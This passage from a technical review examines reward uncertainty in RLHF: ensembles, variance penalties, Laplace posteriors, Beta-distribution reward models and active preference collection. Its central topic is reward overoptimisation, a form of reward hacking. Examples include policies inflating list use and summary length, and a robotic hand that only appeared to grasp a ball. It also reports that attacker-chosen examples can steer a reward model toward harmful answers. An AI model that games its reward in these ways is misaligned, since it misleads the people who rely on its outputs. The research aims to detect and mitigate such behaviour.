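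Suppose this shared part has a variance of 16 and is independent of the rest. It raises the variances in the example from 9 and 1 to 25 and 17, although the uncertainty about the difference between A and B is unchanged. The variance penalty subtracts an extra 16 from both, so the choice stays the same. With the standard-deviation penalty, the choice can change. If A's reward were 4.5, that penalty would give 1.5 for A and 2 for B without the shared part, so B would be chosen. With the shared part, the values would be −0.5 and −1.1, so A would be chosen. This is a reason to prefer the variance penalty, or to compute the variance of each response's advantage over a fixed reference response.

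Ensembles have the same problem, because each member's rewards can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the minimum or median across members is then meaningless. They add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

### Ensembles of reward models

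Most work on uncertain rewards uses ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose one response gets scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, while another gets 2 from every model. The first response has the higher mean, 3 against 2. The second scores higher under the minimum, 2 against −1, and under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, 2 against 1.

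Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the training labels, because human raters often disagree. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final best-of-n score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble mean still led to overoptimisation, but using either of the two cautious rules did not, even at n = 12,500.

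Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five T5 models of each size, up to 3 billion weights, from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the responses of an optimised policy, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

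Reward model ensembles worked best when their members had different pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with the largest models beat the unoptimised policy 90.0% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had found little benefit from reward ensembles and suspected that shared pretraining was the reason.

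Even in the best ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Training a summariser for quality doubled the length of its summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them short and led it to leave out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so penalising disagreement between them could not prevent the changes.

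The same objection applies to a posterior over one adapter, since every sample shares the pretrained base weights. But it may have one advantage, because the Laplace variance comes from a response's gradient and can be large even where ensemble members agree. It is not known whether the variance would be large for a badly placed list, and Yang and colleagues' curves do not show this.

This method of combining Laplace posteriors with an ensemble understates the risk. It treats the m members as independent, so the variance of the average reward is the sum of the members' variances divided by m². For five members that each have a variance of 4, this gives 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for models trained on the same comparisons, the correct figure is about 3.4. The independence formula also implies that using a hundred members would reduce the variance to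 0.04 without any new labels. It also leaves out the disagreement between the members' means. A larger k can't compensate for this omission as it could for a constant factor, because the disagreement varies between responses.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may change the distribution of a reward to make it worse, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The result is an effective reward of

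−β × ln(average of exp(−r/β))

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. For a Gaussian reward it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the RLHF objective, so that nobody has to tune λ.

This default can be far too strict. Coste and colleagues used β = 0.01 in some of their reinforcement-learning runs, which would give λ = 50, while their best λ for best-of-n was 0.5. The Gaussian formula also fails for ensembles whose scores are far from Gaussian. For the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 with β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.8, but the Gaussian one gives −17, far below any member's score. The variance is also uncertain, since an estimate from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

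The derivation also shows that the pessimism comes from the adversary. In the version without an adversary, Hahami and colleagues treat the exponential of a response's reward as the probability that the response is optimal, and average that probability over the posterior. The resulting effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β), which increases with uncertainty.

### Reinforcement learning with uncertain rewards

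Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-n because the policy can learn to produce responses that the original model would almost never have given. When Coste and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 to either rule eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation took a KL penalty 20 times larger, which made the policy considerably worse. Both rules still helped when the reward model had 1.3 billion weights, almost as many as the policy.

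Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles improved reinforcement learning. However, gold-like scores still sometimes fell as training continued, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

An ensemble multiplies the memory and computation needed during training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) makes this objection even to ensembles of LoRA adapters. Hahami and colleagues suggest a Bayesian last layer, which needs only one pass through the network and is similar to the one Xiang and colleagues used for optimisation.

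Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward as it is and change the KL penalty. They multiply each response's contribution to the penalty by the variance of its reward, so the policy can move freely where the reward is reliable and must stay near the reference where it is not. They give the optimal policy as the reference policy times exp(R/(βσ²)), up to a constant factor. This can't be right in general, because adding 10 to every reward would change the policy, although it makes no difference to what they maximise. Solving the problem again gives

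π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp((R − ν)/(βσ²) − 1)

where π₀ is the reference policy and ν is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As the variance of a response grows, its probability approaches 1/e, or 37%, of its original value, whatever its score.

For each combination of policy and reward, one study did 80 training runs with ordinary PPO and 80 with its own version. The average reward was about the same, but results varied less between runs with the new version. With GPT-2 as the policy and an ensemble of ten reward models based on Gemma-2B, the share of runs that ended up worse than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. With Mistral-7B, it fell from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the worst.

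In the experiments with Mistral-7B, Banerjee and colleagues asked a chatbot for a range of plausible scores instead of using a learned posterior. They drew a random reward from that range for training and treated the midpoint as the true reward, so the simulated errors had exactly the variance that the method assumed. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the KL penalty 33 times as strong as the one they describe for the ordinary runs. Some of the added stability may come from the policies changing less. A comparison with a stronger fixed penalty would show how much.

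Raters can also disagree for good reasons, and more data would not remove the resulting uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) capture this aleatoric uncertainty with a reward model that outputs a distribution over the attributes people care about, and they measure epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of such models. They report that rewards with low uncertainty are much more reliable. Penalising epistemic uncertainty makes sense as a defence against overoptimisation, but penalising aleatoric uncertainty would push the policy away from any response on which people's tastes differ.

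The quality of these estimates is hard to measure. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such models, their confidence bounds should be calibrated against the true preference probabilities. A single label does not reveal these probabilities, because it records only which response won.

### Rewards inferred from examples

A reward model can also infer what to prefer from examples in its prompt. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, show the model N example comparisons and have it predict a Beta distribution over the probability that one new response beats another. The distribution has a mean μ, given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and a concentration τ. With μ = 0.8, its standard deviation is 0.18 when τ = 4 and 0.04 when τ = 99. Training is a form of variational inference, and minimises

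−E[ln z] + (λ/N) × KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution)

where z is the probability of the choice that the rater made.

The models had 3 and 4 billion weights. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, slightly above the 70.2% of an ordinary reward model. The examples could also reverse the model's preferences. When they favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them up to 89% of the time. Being able to change the model's preferences this way is useful for adapting to different users but dangerous if an attacker can choose the examples.

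The KL term produced most of the improvement in calibration. Hong and colleagues mixed normal and reversed examples in varying proportions and measured how closely the model's choices matched the mixture. With 32 examples, the average gap was 26 points for an ordinary reward model trained with examples, 25 for the Beta model without the KL term and 10 with it.

It is less clear that τ measures epistemic uncertainty. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a pair is lowest at τ = 2 + N/λ if the same response always wins. The best τ is the same if that response wins only some of the time, since this changes only the best μ. With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the best τ is 82 for every pair, even if the examples are unrelated to the question. A trained network may produce other values, but the objective doesn't favour lower confidence on unfamiliar questions. The model's weights also remain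 a point estimate.

Hong and colleagues used the 4-billion-weight version to train a 1.7-billion-weight policy on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked the final answers. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences between the three trained policies could be due to chance.

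The table lists the largest models in these experiments.

| Study | Source of uncertainty | Largest reward model | Policies | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Laplace posterior over an adapter | 70 million weights | 1.4 billion weights | Best-of-n |
| Coste and colleagues | Ensemble of five | 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | Best-of-n and PPO |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Ensemble of five | 3 billion | T5-large and PaLM-2-XXS | Best-of-n and PPO |
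| Banerjee and colleagues | Ensemble of ten, or a chatbot's stated ranges | 2 billion (ensemble) | GPT-2 (ensemble), up to 7 billion (stated ranges) | PPO |
| Hong and colleagues | Beta distribution predicted from examples | 4 billion | 1.7 billion | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |

Researchers have done some tests of reward uncertainty in models with billions of weights and in reinforcement learning, but they have not tested the Laplace posterior over an adapter in either setting.

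### Choosing which preferences to collect

Uncertainty can also guide which comparisons to ask people for. Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with an epistemic neural network, a design Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2021. Such a network takes an extra random input, and each value of that input produces a different reward function, which serves as a sample from an approximate posterior. Dwaracherla's team varied only a small set of layers on top of a frozen language model, so drawing more samples took little extra computation.

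Their best method was a double form of Thompson sampling. For each prompt, it draws two reward functions and has the rater compare their top-scoring responses. If both functions score the same response highest, there is little to learn, so the method draws again. In tests with raters simulated by a model, it needed far fewer comparisons than random pairing to reach the same quality. Nirjhar Das and colleagues proposed a related method for choosing informative comparisons in the same year.

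In the earlier example, a penalty would steer a finished chatbot away from response A, which has a reward of 6 and a variance of 9. But A is a good response to ask a person about, because it may be excellent, and if it isn't, the answer corrects the reward model. The unknown constant for each prompt doesn't matter here, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. However, Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that epistemic neural networks, like ensembles, are too confident far from the training data. If so, a method that requests labels only where its samples disagree would miss the errors those samples share.

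Collecting labels on the policy's latest responses would also address the cause of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total movement over j rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the gold score by b × d × ln j. They did not test the assumptions behind this estimate, including that a and b stay the same in every round.

Aouad and colleagues give a limit on what any use of the labels can achieve. They model the true rewards of responses as independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the reference policy is then at most

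σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a new prompt. Because this holds for every way of using the comparisons, even a perfect posterior cannot exceed it.

They tested how the gain grows with data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on their rewards, so it doesn't cover active collection, which uses earlier comparisons to choose the next pair. Active collection might therefore do better than the limit suggests.

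None of these methods can detect a bias that the raters share. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people really want, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of their labels at random, and random errors largely cancel out as data accumulate. But if most raters believe the hand is grasping the ball, more comparisons narrow the posterior around the wrong reward, which also shrinks the penalty for uncertainty.
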